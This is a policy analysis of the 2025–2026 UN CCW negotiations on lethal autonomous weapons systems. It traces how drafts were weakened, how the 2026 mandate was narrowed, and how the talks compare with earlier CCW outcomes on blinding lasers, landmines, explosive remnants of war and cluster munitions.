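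This was slow, but delegations had to explain which words they could not accept and why. Reaching Critical Will's *GGE on autonomous weapons engages in interactive discussions during its first session* (2025) said delegations had "more clarity about the reasons behind each other's positions" and called some of those reasons "quite problematic".

### The version of 18 December 2025

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS has five parts, called boxes. Its opening line describes the wording as provisional consensus, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has". The group had not met formally since September, so this was the chair's reading of where delegations stood.

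Box I characterizes a LAWS as at least one weapon combined with other technology in a single working system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person sets the target parameters beforehand, or if someone can use it without killing anyone. India, Israel and Russia had long insisted on the word "lethal", which most states wanted to drop. This compromise kept the word but removed much of its effect. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports worries that "identify" would narrow the definition. A weapon that leaves identification to a person might then fall outside it.

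**Box II, on the application of IHL,** restates existing law. IHL applies to the development and use of LAWS, and its obligations fall on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines".

**Box III, prohibitions and human control.** The first prohibitions also follow existing law. States may not use LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering. They also may not direct LAWS at civilians, or use them when nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as IHL requires. A further paragraph covers manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer, which the 2023 conclusion left out. But this paragraph lets states keep or acquire a few banned weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair told observers that he had taken this exception from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. One participant replied that the chair had left out that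 treaty's reporting and transparency duties.

The box next covers "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states need in order to ensure that the use and effects of LAWS are lawful. The phrase combines the American term with the one most other states preferred. The suggested measures include a responsible chain of command, limits on targets and duration, a way to deactivate the weapon, and a ban on letting machine learning significantly change its mission without human intervention.

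Under **Box IV**, on life-cycle measures, states should carry out legal reviews, test weapons in realistic conditions, train operators, and try to prevent both bias in data and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. In 2021 Russia and the United States had called it premature to include the risk of bias. Legal reviews are already compulsory for parties to a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and some observers disliked seeing them listed as something states merely "should" do.

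**Box V** covers accountability. States and individuals remain responsible because they cannot transfer accountability to a machine. States must have internal mechanisms to investigate and report possible violations, and should give operators interfaces they can understand.

Sixteen months of revision had made some provisions weaker and others more specific:

| Subject | Draft of August 2024 | Draft of December 2025 |
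|---|---|---|
| Human control | Ban on LAWS without "appropriate control or human judgement" | No separate ban; judgement and control "needed" for legal compliance |
| Predictability | Effects "must be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" | Requirement gone; ban remains on use when nobody can anticipate the effects |
| Limits on targets, duration and area | States "must" impose them | States "should" impose them |
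| Manufacture and acquisition | No specific rule | States "shall refrain" if the weapon cannot comply with IHL, with exceptions |
| Use only against military objects | Absent | States "should" ensure it |

Read literally, the measure in the last row would stop armies from aiming these weapons at people, even enemy soldiers, whom IHL allows them to attack. The ICRC proposed a similar restriction in 2021, and the group split over it. In December 2025 this measure was only a recommendation in a chair's draft, and parts of that draft were removed after objections in 2026.

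### Three groups of states

Austria, Brazil, Mexico, Pakistan and many others wanted a treaty. Several of them, along with the International Committee of the Red Cross, argued that international humanitarian law requires value judgements that cannot be delegated to a machine. They also objected on ethical grounds to letting an algorithm, even an accurate one, decide whom to kill. China appears on Bruun's 2021 list of states that had recommended a binding instrument.

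Russia, the United States, India and Israel held that existing law was sufficient, though they did not all want the same outcome. In 2021 France, Japan, Russia and the United States maintained that IHL does not explicitly require human involvement, and that delegating some tasks to machines could improve compliance. On this view, a premature ban could do harm because a more accurate weapon might kill fewer civilians, and terms such as "explainable" would add tests that the law has never contained. Russia opposed new rules but would have accepted a manual or a compendium of existing law. The United States promoted a code of conduct. In 2025 it also submitted draft articles with ten allies on prohibitions and other measures "on the basis of" IHL, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The United States was therefore willing to spell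 out what existing law implies for these weapons, though not to create new law.

The states between these camps moved the most. In 2019 France and Germany wanted a political declaration, and in 2021 France was still warning against premature regulation. But in September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement read out by Brazil that the rolling text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument". France and Germany endorsed the statement when the group submitted it as a working paper that November. By the end of the year 46 states had taken this position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The statement left open whether the instrument should be binding, which probably made it easier to join. The working paper's supporters did not include the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel or Britain.

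### Thirty-one minutes

The parties had little chance to discuss the statement together. Their annual meeting on 12 November 2025 lasted 31 minutes (Varella 2025, *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*), though they had originally scheduled three days for it. Its Ugandan president had accepted the nomination on the understanding that delegates would skip the general debate and take only the necessary administrative decisions, and nobody obstructed the meeting from the floor.

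Earlier obstruction probably explains why they chose such a short format. In May 2023 the expert group excluded observers from its last day at Russia's insistence, and disputes over procedure then took up much of the next two annual meetings. Varella thought this history also made it hard to find anyone willing to preside over the 2026 Review Conference. The 2025 meeting set dates for that conference and for two more sessions of the expert group, so the process survived, but it lost a year of political debate.

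### What existed by the end of 2025

The talks gave governments a common way of dividing up the problem. At a late-night session in 2019, Russia was still denying that autonomy was a key characteristic of autonomous weapons. By August 2024, a "two-tier approach" had broad support. It would ban weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law and regulate the rest. In den Bosch also thought that everybody accepted the need for some human involvement, though this agreement is less impressive given his explanation that "no military has an interest in unpredictable and unreliable weapon systems."

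Governments also learned about one another's armed forces. Australia described its "system of control" over weapons in 2019, and Russia submitted a paper in 2023 on how its military planned to develop and use weapons with AI. Seventy-five parties attended the August 2024 session, alongside the ICRC and 19 non-governmental and 6 academic organizations. Many of these delegates were probably new to machine learning in 2014, and any later treaty talks could draw on what they had learned since.

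But the parties had adopted no definition of the weapons and no minimum level of human control, and they had not decided whether to write a treaty. Even the rolling text had no arrangements for verification, and it proposed only a voluntary exchange of information between states, on legal reviews. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) found evidence of convergence in the text but urged states to treat it as a basis for negotiations, "not an end in itself". The group had last agreed on substantive conclusions in May 2023.

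## What did objections remove from the autonomous weapons texts of 2026?

The group next agreed on substance in September 2026, when it adopted a report with a full set of elements for an instrument. UNODA (2026) lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, along with its earlier drafts. The chair dated the adoption to 4 September, while Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) put it in the early hours of 5 September. Both dates are defensible because the delegates had stopped the clock.

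Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down". The drafts make it possible to check this provision by provision.

### Three versions of the text

Some later changes strengthened the text. In January 2026 Acheson recorded complaints that the December version left out predictability, reliability and traceability. By July the chair's draft report required all three, as well as explainability, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that over the same months the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text rose from over 40 to over 70.

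In the table below, the July column relies mainly on the ICRC's paper. "Apparently kept" means that later accounts describe the provision as something the group dropped or failed to settle in September. The last column is based on Human Rights Watch, press reports, and comments by the chair and delegations on the report a week after its adoption.

| Provision | Rolling text, December 2025 | Draft report, July 2026 | Adopted report, September 2026 |
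|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Not required | Required | Removed; it must be possible to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects |
| Ethical considerations | States should ensure "due regard" for them | Apparently kept | Removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | Apparently kept | References removed |
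| Applicable law | International law, "in particular IHL" | Apparently kept | IHL only |
| Human review of targets | A person should assess legal obligations, including for target selection | Apparently kept | Removed |
| Use only against military objects | States "should" ensure it | Gone | Not restored |
| Manufacture, stockpiling and transfer of LAWS that cannot comply with IHL | States "shall refrain", with exceptions | Kept | Removed |
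| Review of modified systems | States "should" ensure it | Apparently kept | Left for later talks |

The restriction to military objects disappeared before the September session began. The ICRC wanted it back, in a version that would allow attacks only on objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but may no longer be one by the time an autonomous weapon reaches it. The ICRC also proposed a ban on weapons triggered by the presence of people. It asked for both so that the text would not "merely restate" existing law.

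The chair next deleted the paragraph on manufacture, on 3 September, after the dispute over "shall" and "should". Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion, and the chair suggested that later negotiations might return to the subject. Under the adopted report, states still may not use a weapon incapable of complying with IHL, but the text against building or selling one is gone.

That morning the chair was still trying to save the paragraph on predictability. He told delegates that some of them did not regard its concepts as agreed IHL terms or share an interpretation of them, but that the paragraph held "great importance for a large number of delegations". He kept it and added explanations of what each concept required, as the United Nations transcript shows.

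American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards from the text on the last day of the talks, according to a Washington Post investigation relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The investigation drew on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks. In nearly 15 hours of revisions, the diplomats cut the requirements that weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", the reference to ethics, and a provision for humans to review AI-identified targets before an attack. The UN cameras were off and civil society observers had left the room. The two delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly twice the number sent by many other countries. Smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes, according to 谭's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a report for the Chinese state agency Xinhua.

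The narrowing from international law to IHL is harder to assess. The ICRC had warned that autonomous weapons built to attack people could end up with the police, who under human rights law may use force only when it is absolutely necessary. A text confined to IHL does not cover police use. But the CCW is about armed conflict, so the narrower wording fits its subject. The chair later described the standard as "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is a little wider than IHL.

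### What survived

The report contains the first characterization of LAWS that no party has blocked. The United States said such a characterization had "long eluded us" and counted it among the group's two main advances. Whether a system fits the characterization depends on what it can do. The chair put on record that the group had considered and not adopted proposals based on the purpose of a system's design or its primary function. A government therefore cannot exclude a weapon from the definition by describing it as a surveillance drone that can also shoot.

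Delegations also narrowed the definition in another way. Some wanted to leave out "fire-and-forget" weapons, such as a missile that guides itself after launch, and the final version excludes systems that engage a "specific group of targets". In a United Nations transcript from 4 September, the chair explained that this means a group the attackers have picked out themselves. The definition excludes a missile that finds a particular column of tanks chosen by a commander, but covers a weapon that searches an area for any tanks and selects which ones to hit.

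The United States also singled out the passages on human involvement as an advance. These passages describe control and human judgment as necessary for compliance with the law and list measures for exercising them, though Panama complained that some of the practical guidance was gone. According to Italy, people may exercise this control "directly or indirectly". Chapters on risk reduction and accountability also remain.

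Some mandatory language survived. Just before the final evening session, Türkiye stated for the record that it read six paragraphs that used "must" as reflecting only obligations each state already has. Türkiye has not joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that makes legal reviews compulsory, so on its reading the paragraph on those reviews gives it no new duty. It added that the references to human judgment do not require constant direct control over a weapon.

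### Weaker than the Pentagon's own rules

The United States, one of the main objectors, had already published its own policy on autonomy in weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 of January 2023. 谭 notes that several of the directive's provisions resemble those that negotiators deleted in Geneva.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing, and any use of AI in these weapons must follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which include traceability and reliability. American diplomats helped remove requirements on these points from an international text, though their own armed forces were already supposed to meet them.

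The comparison does not work for every deletion. A rule that humans must review every target chosen by AI would have gone beyond American policy. Sari (2026) points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so any assessment it reserves to the operator is a human one. But the directive does not require a person to check every target. It allows weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention, though most of them must pass a review by senior officials before development and again before fielding.

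Still, on at least three subjects the text ended up less strict than what one of its main objectors already does, so "lowest common denominator" is, if anything, too generous for those passages. In terms of the five-state example, State 1 would have accepted a strictness of 2, but the group settled for less.

One explanation is that a government treats its own policy differently from an international commitment, even a non-binding one. The Pentagon can rewrite its directive whenever it wants. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but the new version had not appeared by late September. American diplomats were therefore negotiating while their country's rules were under revision, and any wording they accepted in Geneva might have been awkward to drop at home. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) shows that even the directive's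 definitions were in dispute that summer.

The US delegate gave a legal reason on 3 September, saying that the text had to state legal principles accurately and distinguish them from everything else. This was delicate because the states in the room belonged to different treaties. A state can consistently demand traceability from its own army as good practice and deny that the law requires it. But this argument explains only some of the cuts. The December text already said only that states "should" ensure regard for ethical considerations, which was clearly not a statement of existing law.

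Russia told the September preparatory meeting for the UN's Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties that human control was important for compliance with international humanitarian law, but that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

In 2019 the United States, one of the objectors, insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase. In 2026 it praised a text that requires control as well as judgment. This was probably a real concession, since the United States had held out for years, but a small one, because the text does not specify how much control is enough.

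### The mandate loses its verbs and nouns

The report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus what the group should do next. Support for negotiations was at its highest level yet. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the elements, 66 of them CCW parties. By September the count was 76, including a majority of CCW parties (70 of 128). JURIST reports that at the midpoint of the November conference, the campaign recorded 98 states as supporting or open to negotiating a binding instrument. The count of 98 includes states that were only open to the idea, so the rise from 76 does not mean that 22 governments changed their minds.

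Russia held up the opening on Monday, 16 November, over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The delegates later moved behind closed doors. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording of the mandate from there:

| Time | Main wording under discussion |
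|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A "protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol"; then the same without the presumption |
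| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

A clear majority had backed the first version. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to finish the treaty in one year instead of two. Few people seemed to know what a "framework protocol" would be, since the CCW is already a framework convention with protocols attached.

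Russia reportedly refused the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", although the convention's full title begins with nearly the same phrase as the latter. The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions, according to JURIST. Accounts again differ on who was to blame. Løvold and JURIST name both countries, while Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), summarizing the Guardian, names only Russia as objecting on the last night. The session ended just before five in the morning.

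The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions allowing any negotiations. Delegates suspected a bargaining tactic but had no way to confirm it.

Of the two main changes, the loss of "protocol" matters more than the loss of "negotiate". In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime. Its mandate named the legal form in advance, and the committee produced a treaty. The CCW mandate for 2027 and 2028 leaves the form open until the drafting is done, so any party that dislikes the result can refuse to make it binding. The group will recommend a form, but it also works by consensus.

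The new mandate, a two-year task of drafting an instrument, was close to what the reluctant states had already offered. In September the United States had asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings each year and specialist subgroups, and had spoken of "the elaboration of an instrument", while Russia had said the group "should remain a forum for discussions". The new task goes somewhat further than that, and further than the old mandate to "consider and formulate", wording that was still under consideration on Thursday. The majority therefore got slightly more than the minimum on the task itself, but nothing on the instrument's legal force.

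Russia had something to lose if the conference failed. The old mandate was running out, and Russia had called the CCW the best possible platform and said that discussing the weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive. Supporters of a treaty might have let the conference fail and gone elsewhere, but many of them did not want to leave either. South Africa, which asked for a clear negotiating mandate, also cautioned against moving the talks outside the convention. Panama came closest to a threat when it doubted that another round of the same discussions was worth the cost and proposed cutting the group to at most five days of meetings if the mandate stayed the same. It also raised Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties can convene a conference. Because the majority was divided on whether it could do without the forum, Russia could risk waiting until half past three.

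### Two ways of measuring progress

The chair called the elements "a monumental result". He said each delegation had made difficult concessions and none got exactly what it wanted. Britain welcomed the outcome as "a significant milestone" and said it showed the CCW's continuing value. Russia welcomed the consensus and hoped the Review Conference would endorse the report. India said the elements made the eleven guiding principles of 2019 more concrete.

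Austria told the same September meeting that the result was "quite below our expectations". It said a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, after three years of work. But it also called the agreement on core elements no minor feat and a solid basis for a treaty. Human Rights Watch also considered the remaining text a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The ICRC had said the same of the July draft and urged states to preserve it.

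The two camps largely agree on what the text contains. The chair compared it with 2023, when the parties had no common characterization of the weapons and only a few sentences about limits on their use. Austria compared it with the draft that existed at the start of the week. Both comparisons are fair, since the text improves on the 2023 position but falls short of that draft.

They disagreed more sharply about the November mandate. Switzerland had warned in September that merely extending the old mandate would not match the urgency of the problem. Its ambassador, Julien Thöni, presided over the conference and defended the compromise, arguing that consensus had ruled out an immediate treaty mandate. According to Sputnik's *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026), he said the coming work would settle which weapons IHL bans and which it allows subject to regulation. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute,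 a campaign and research group, called the result "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years.

Thöni's defence depends on what the group does next. The September report already contains prohibitions on some weapons and measures for others, but the delegates removed the words "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate on the last night. The group can still draft both, but a state that wants neither can now cite the deletion.

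### What the drafts cannot show

The deletions between July and September show only part of what the need for consensus kept out of the text, because the chair wrote the July draft for a consensus forum. He reminded delegates that the report was not a sum of what they all wanted but "what we collectively can agree to". He had presumably left out or softened a good deal before anyone objected, and the ban on targeting people that the ICRC wanted was not in the draft at all.

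The count of deleted provisions may also exaggerate the effect of objections. A chair who expects to lose some provisions can include a few to concede. A government that privately doubts the requirement for "explainable" weapons can support it in public if it is sure that Russia or the United States will remove it. In a vote, that government would have to state its real position. On 3 September, before the final cuts, Canada, France and South Korea were ready to accept a text that had already lost the paragraph on manufacture, and Japan was broadly supportive. They may have thought the deadline left little chance of a stronger text, or the loss may not have mattered much to them.

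The text's legal status also affected what states would accept. Portugal said there was more room for flexibility because "we are not negotiating a treaty", and France made a similar point. Some states that could accept a strong provision in a non-binding report might have opposed it in a protocol, so a majority vote might not have turned the July draft into law.

The drafts also cannot show how the objectors would have behaved if a vote had been possible. The United States and Russia might have offered compromises earlier to avoid being outvoted. Or they might have stopped sending lawyers to the talks and ignored the outcome, leaving a stricter text that did not cover two of the armies it was meant for.

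## Why did the same weapons convention ban blinding lasers but not cluster munitions?

The CCW parties have worked by consensus on every weapon they have taken up. They banned blinding lasers in 1995, restricted landmines in 1996 and agreed in 2003 on who must clear unexploded munitions. In 2011 they tried to regulate cluster munitions but adopted nothing. Something other than the decision rule must account for the different results.

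### A ban in four half-days

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare it illegal to use lasers against people. A few states interested in such weapons objected, and most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), written by an ICRC lawyer who followed the subject from expert meetings to treaty. Governments preparing the first CCW Review Conference wanted to talk about landmines, and only persistent Swedish pressure left room for a new protocol on lasers.

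The ICRC collected evidence at four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991, one of them held largely to answer the argument that it is better to blind a soldier than to kill him. Peters (1996) argues in *Blinding Laser Weapons* that rifles and other conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they wound, so a soldier blinded by a laser would probably have survived being shot instead. In 1994 the ICRC published a brochure with soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War on the cover.

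The ban on blinding lasers also appealed to self-interest. A blinding laser would cost no more than a rifle, and experts at the 1991 meeting thought rich countries could keep the weapon to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. The US Marine Corps worried that its own troops risked permanent blindness whenever they looked at an enemy through binoculars.

By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol and only the United States opposed having one at all. Members of Congress pressed President Clinton, who replied in February that talks on lasers might distract from landmines. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, which helped prompt a Pentagon review, and in July 51 members of Congress signed another letter. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference, Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed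 to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and backed negotiations for a treaty.

The American armed forces gave up little. Peters cites some estimates that the United States had spent over $400 million on laser weapons without fully fielding one. Perry found few senior officers who thought blinding useful or appropriate, and another Pentagon official saw "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. But the policy did change American plans. On 31 August, the day before Perry's announcement, the army had ordered 75 rifle-mounted lasers, the first of about 2,500 it planned to buy. The Pentagon cancelled that programme on 5 October, while delegates in Vienna were finishing the protocol.

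At the Vienna conference, the German chair set aside four half-days to discuss lasers. The ban in the United Nations' *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use* (1995) covers laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye permanently. That phrase comes from the policy of US Defense Secretary William Perry, so on its central point the conference adopted a limit that the United States, its most reluctant member, had just accepted.

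The laser protocol went slightly further in other provisions. France read "specifically" as "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser with a second purpose, so the ICRC persuaded delegates to write that blinding need only be "one of their combat functions". The United States wanted a blindness threshold of 20/400 vision, but the protocol uses 20/200, which covers less severe injuries. Austria won a ban on transferring the weapons after several doubtful governments sought new instructions.

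Ten states also wanted to ban production. Four refused, arguing that a production ban would need verification, which there was no time to negotiate. Britain and the United States rejected a general rule against blinding people with lasers because they feared that soldiers using ordinary rangefinders could face war crimes charges. The protocol instead requires governments to take "all feasible precautions" against blinding, and it exempts incidental blinding by legitimate military lasers, including those used against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck saw a problem with this exemption, because a laser pointed at binoculars leaves the binoculars intact and blinds whoever is holding them. Fifteen states said they had wanted something stricter.

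Governments disagreed about how far the protocol went beyond existing law. India and Sweden thought humanitarian law already forbade deliberate blinding. US Army lawyers had concluded in 1988 that it was lawful, so on the American view the protocol created a new prohibition. Less than three weeks after the protocol was adopted, an army lawyer argued that it banned only the mass blinding of soldiers, not the blinding of individuals. Perry rejected this reading the following May.

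The theory of least ambitious programmes takes each government's preferences as given, but campaigners and legislators changed what the United States wanted on blinding lasers before the conference opened. The United States was also the only objector, which the theory counts as favourable to agreement. However, Doswald-Beck's account of the US reversal mostly describes events in Washington and shows little sign of bargaining in Geneva.

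### Mines: more pressure, less agreement

The same conference dealt mainly with landmines. Nearly 70 non-governmental organizations followed the proceedings, and an international media campaign was pressing for a total ban on anti-personnel mines, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Yet the talks on mines broke down in Vienna, and the parties needed two more sessions in Geneva before they adopted an amended Protocol II in May 1996.

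The amended protocol extended the 1980 rules, which had applied only to wars between states, to civil wars. It also required anti-personnel mines to be detectable with common equipment. Those scattered from aircraft or artillery had to destroy themselves, and armies could use long-lived ones only inside marked and guarded areas. States with large stocks of simple mines, such as China and Russia, accepted the stricter rules in return for the right to delay the most expensive technical requirements for up to nine years. But anti-personnel mines remained legal, and supporters of a total ban pursued a separate treaty, signed in Ottawa in 1997.

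Lasers and mines offer the clearest comparison in the convention's history because the same governments discussed both at the same conference under the same consensus rule. Mines attracted more public anger but got the weaker text, so public pressure cannot be the whole explanation. The more obvious difference is that many armies owned mines and planned to use them, while none relied on blinding lasers.

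### Protocol V: duties without a banned weapon

Protocol V, adopted in November 2003, covers explosive remnants of war, meaning shells, bombs and other munitions that armies abandon or that fail to explode. The ICRC had proposed such an agreement in 2000. Whoever controls the territory after the fighting must clear the remnants. A party that fired the munitions but no longer holds the ground must help "where feasible", and armies must, as far as practicable, record what they used.

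Governments with large arsenals were unwilling to accept compulsory standards for making munitions more reliable, so the protocol only encourages such standards. Its main clearance duties also exclude remnants of earlier wars. Still, it was the first treaty to give states a general duty to clear unexploded munitions other than mines and similar devices. That duty didn't require any state to give up a weapon, which probably made consensus much easier.

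The 2002 mandate for these talks told experts to negotiate "an instrument" without specifying that it should be binding, yet the talks produced a binding protocol. Leaving the legal form open therefore does not always prevent a binding agreement, which is relevant to the autonomous weapons group's present task. However, the 2002 mandate included the verb "negotiate", which Russia refused to accept in 2026, and it limited the talks to cleaning up after wars.

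### When the ambitious states said no

Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. Some of the smaller explosives fail to go off and can kill civilians decades later. When the CCW made no progress on cluster munitions, Norway started separate treaty talks, known as the Oslo process. In response, the United States reversed its position in 2007 and called for negotiations in the CCW, according to Article 36's *Cluster munitions and the CCW*. The Oslo talks produced a complete ban in 2008, but the CCW talks continued, mainly for the benefit of states that would not join the ban.

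The CCW's 2011 draft would have required states to destroy cluster munitions made before 1980. They could have kept newer ones with a failure rate of 1% or less, or with a single safeguard mechanism, according to The Christian Century's *Humanitarian concerns stall cluster bomb accord*. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all supported the draft, which was unusual because critics of consensus most often accuse these states of blocking agreement.

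The United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011) lists a series of deletions that the United States proposed on the last afternoon. Opponents had complained that the draft could be read as authorizing the use of cluster munitions, so the United States offered to remove the provisions on use. France called this a genuine concession. After a break of less than an hour, Costa Rica replied on behalf of 50 states that the new version was no better, because it would leave every form of use unregulated. The president then asked whether any party opposed adoption. Honduras was surprised by the question because it had just joined 49 other states in opposing the draft, and Nigeria remarked that a less enlightened audience might have heard an invitation to stand up against the United States.

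The draft's supporters had a serious case. India said it would cover the producers and holders of more than 85% of the world's cluster munitions. France, which had joined the 2008 treaty, estimated that the protocol would affect four or five times as many stocks as that treaty alone. Ukraine would have had to give up over 60% of its 700,000-ton stockpile. Israel pointed out that states outside the 2008 treaty were bound only by the general rules of humanitarian law, so any protocol would have been a step forward for them.

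Opponents worried about what the text would permit. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Bombs* (2011) called it an attempt to weaken a comprehensive ban. Arms Control Association's *CCW Review Conference Fails to Reach Consensus on Weak Cluster Munitions Protocol* argued that it would have legitimized the most dangerous types for years. Many governments also had legal reasons. According to Article 36's *Anti-cluster bomb norm shows strength at UN talks*, the European Parliament maintained that signatories of the 2008 treaty were obliged to reject the draft. France answered that a limit on pollution does not legitimize pollution up to that limit, and that a treaty so easily undermined could not be worth much.

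Some of the critics were open to a protocol in principle. Ireland's government had been ready to negotiate one compatible with the 2008 treaty, according to the Oireachtas parliamentary record (2012). Switzerland also wanted a supplement to the treaty but found the proposed one too weak. Denmark joined the 50 and then told the meeting that failing to agree on anything would serve no one's interests.

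In the five-state example, State 9 accepts a rule of 2 because it is closer to 9 than no rule is. The states that blocked the 2011 draft instead rejected a rule weaker than the one they wanted. They already had a strict rule among themselves, and they expected a UN text that allowed some cluster munitions to reduce the pressure on other states to join it. If they were right, the draft was worse than no agreement; otherwise, they gave up the destruction of millions of old munitions to protect a treaty that was not in danger. France called the decision a gamble.

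The draft might have passed in a vote. The Arms Control Association reported that more than 50 of the convention's 114 parties opposed it, but Poland noted that 50 states were not a majority, and at least one of them, Nigeria, was only an observer. Consensus let the most ambitious states block the draft, a power usually used by the least ambitious.

### The four cases compared

| | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Landmines, 1996 | Explosive remnants, 2003 | Cluster munitions, 2011 |
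|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low | High for many armies | No weapon at stake | High for the main holders |
| Deployed stocks | Almost none | Large, in depots and in the ground | Munitions of nearly every kind | Large |
| Number of holders | A few developers | Most armies | Nearly all armies | Dozens of states |
| Clarity of the prohibited object | High, by designed purpose | Mixed, with rules varying by type of mine | Nothing prohibited | Mixed, by age, failure rate and safeguards |
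| Public pressure | Moderate, for a ban | Very strong, for a ban | Moderate | Strong, against the draft |
| Outside alternative | None | None until after adoption | None on general clearance | A complete ban, in force since 2010 |
| Result | Ban on use and transfer | Restrictions on use, design and transfer | Duties to clear and assist | Nothing adopted |

The table suggests that consensus can produce a ban when hardly any state needs the weapon. But blinding lasers combined low value, a lack of stocks and a small number of developers, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these three conditions. Together they were still not enough, because all three were already present in January 1995, when the United States still opposed a ban. If Congress and the campaigners had been less active, the United States might have vetoed it.

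The cluster munitions case complicates the idea that an outside option helps. As the theory predicts, the Oslo process led the United States to negotiate under the convention in 2007. But the treaty that came out of Oslo then gave 50 states a reason to reject any agreement reached under the convention. This was the only one of the four negotiations that took place alongside a stricter treaty, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

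### Are autonomous weapons like blinding lasers?

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often cite the laser protocol. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, written with a Harvard law clinic in 2015, argues that governments have already banned one weapon before it reached the battlefield and can do so again. In 1995, governments disagreed about whether blinding lasers were already illegal but agreed that a specific rule would be clearer. They also worried about losing useful technology, but armies kept using lasers to guide weapons, and surgeons now use them to correct eyesight.

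Human Rights Watch also used the Martens Clause, an old provision of the laws of war, to draw a parallel between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause leaves people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Opponents of both weapons have appealed to these principles, in the case of lasers because of the injury they cause and in the case of autonomous weapons because a machine would decide whom to kill.

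Crootof's *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) lists twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed, including that the weapon is ineffective, armies have substitutes for it and others can detect violations. Many of these conditions favoured the laser ban. For instance, an army could get much the same result with a laser that dazzles temporarily. Crootof found only one condition clearly in favour of a ban on autonomous weapons, an active campaign, and so compared these weapons to crossbows and submarines, which governments tried and failed to ban. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Autonomy in weapons systems* similarly describes blinding lasers as an exotic niche and compares autonomy to the change from horses to combustion engines.

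Human Rights Watch conceded that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, and concluded that this made a ban more urgent. That is a good reason to want a ban, but it does not answer Crootof's question of whether states would agree to one. A government with a veto is likely to protect a weapon that could transform warfare.

Commentators also dispute whether the laser ban is worth copying. *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, a guest post on Just Security, notes that the law forbids lasers designed to blind people but permits lasers that burn them to death. It questions whether states should ban a particular technology based on the science and emotions of one period. Crootof calls the distinction "morally bizarre" but explainable, since states knew precisely which weapon they were giving up and had other ways to get the same result.

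Part of Crootof's assessment is out of date. Governments had no common idea of what an autonomous weapon was in 2015, but they have had an agreed characterization since September 2026. In the 1995 laser protocol, delegates separated forbidden lasers from useful ones by what the designers had intended. The 2026 characterization is based on what a system can do, so it includes many weapons that armies want to keep.

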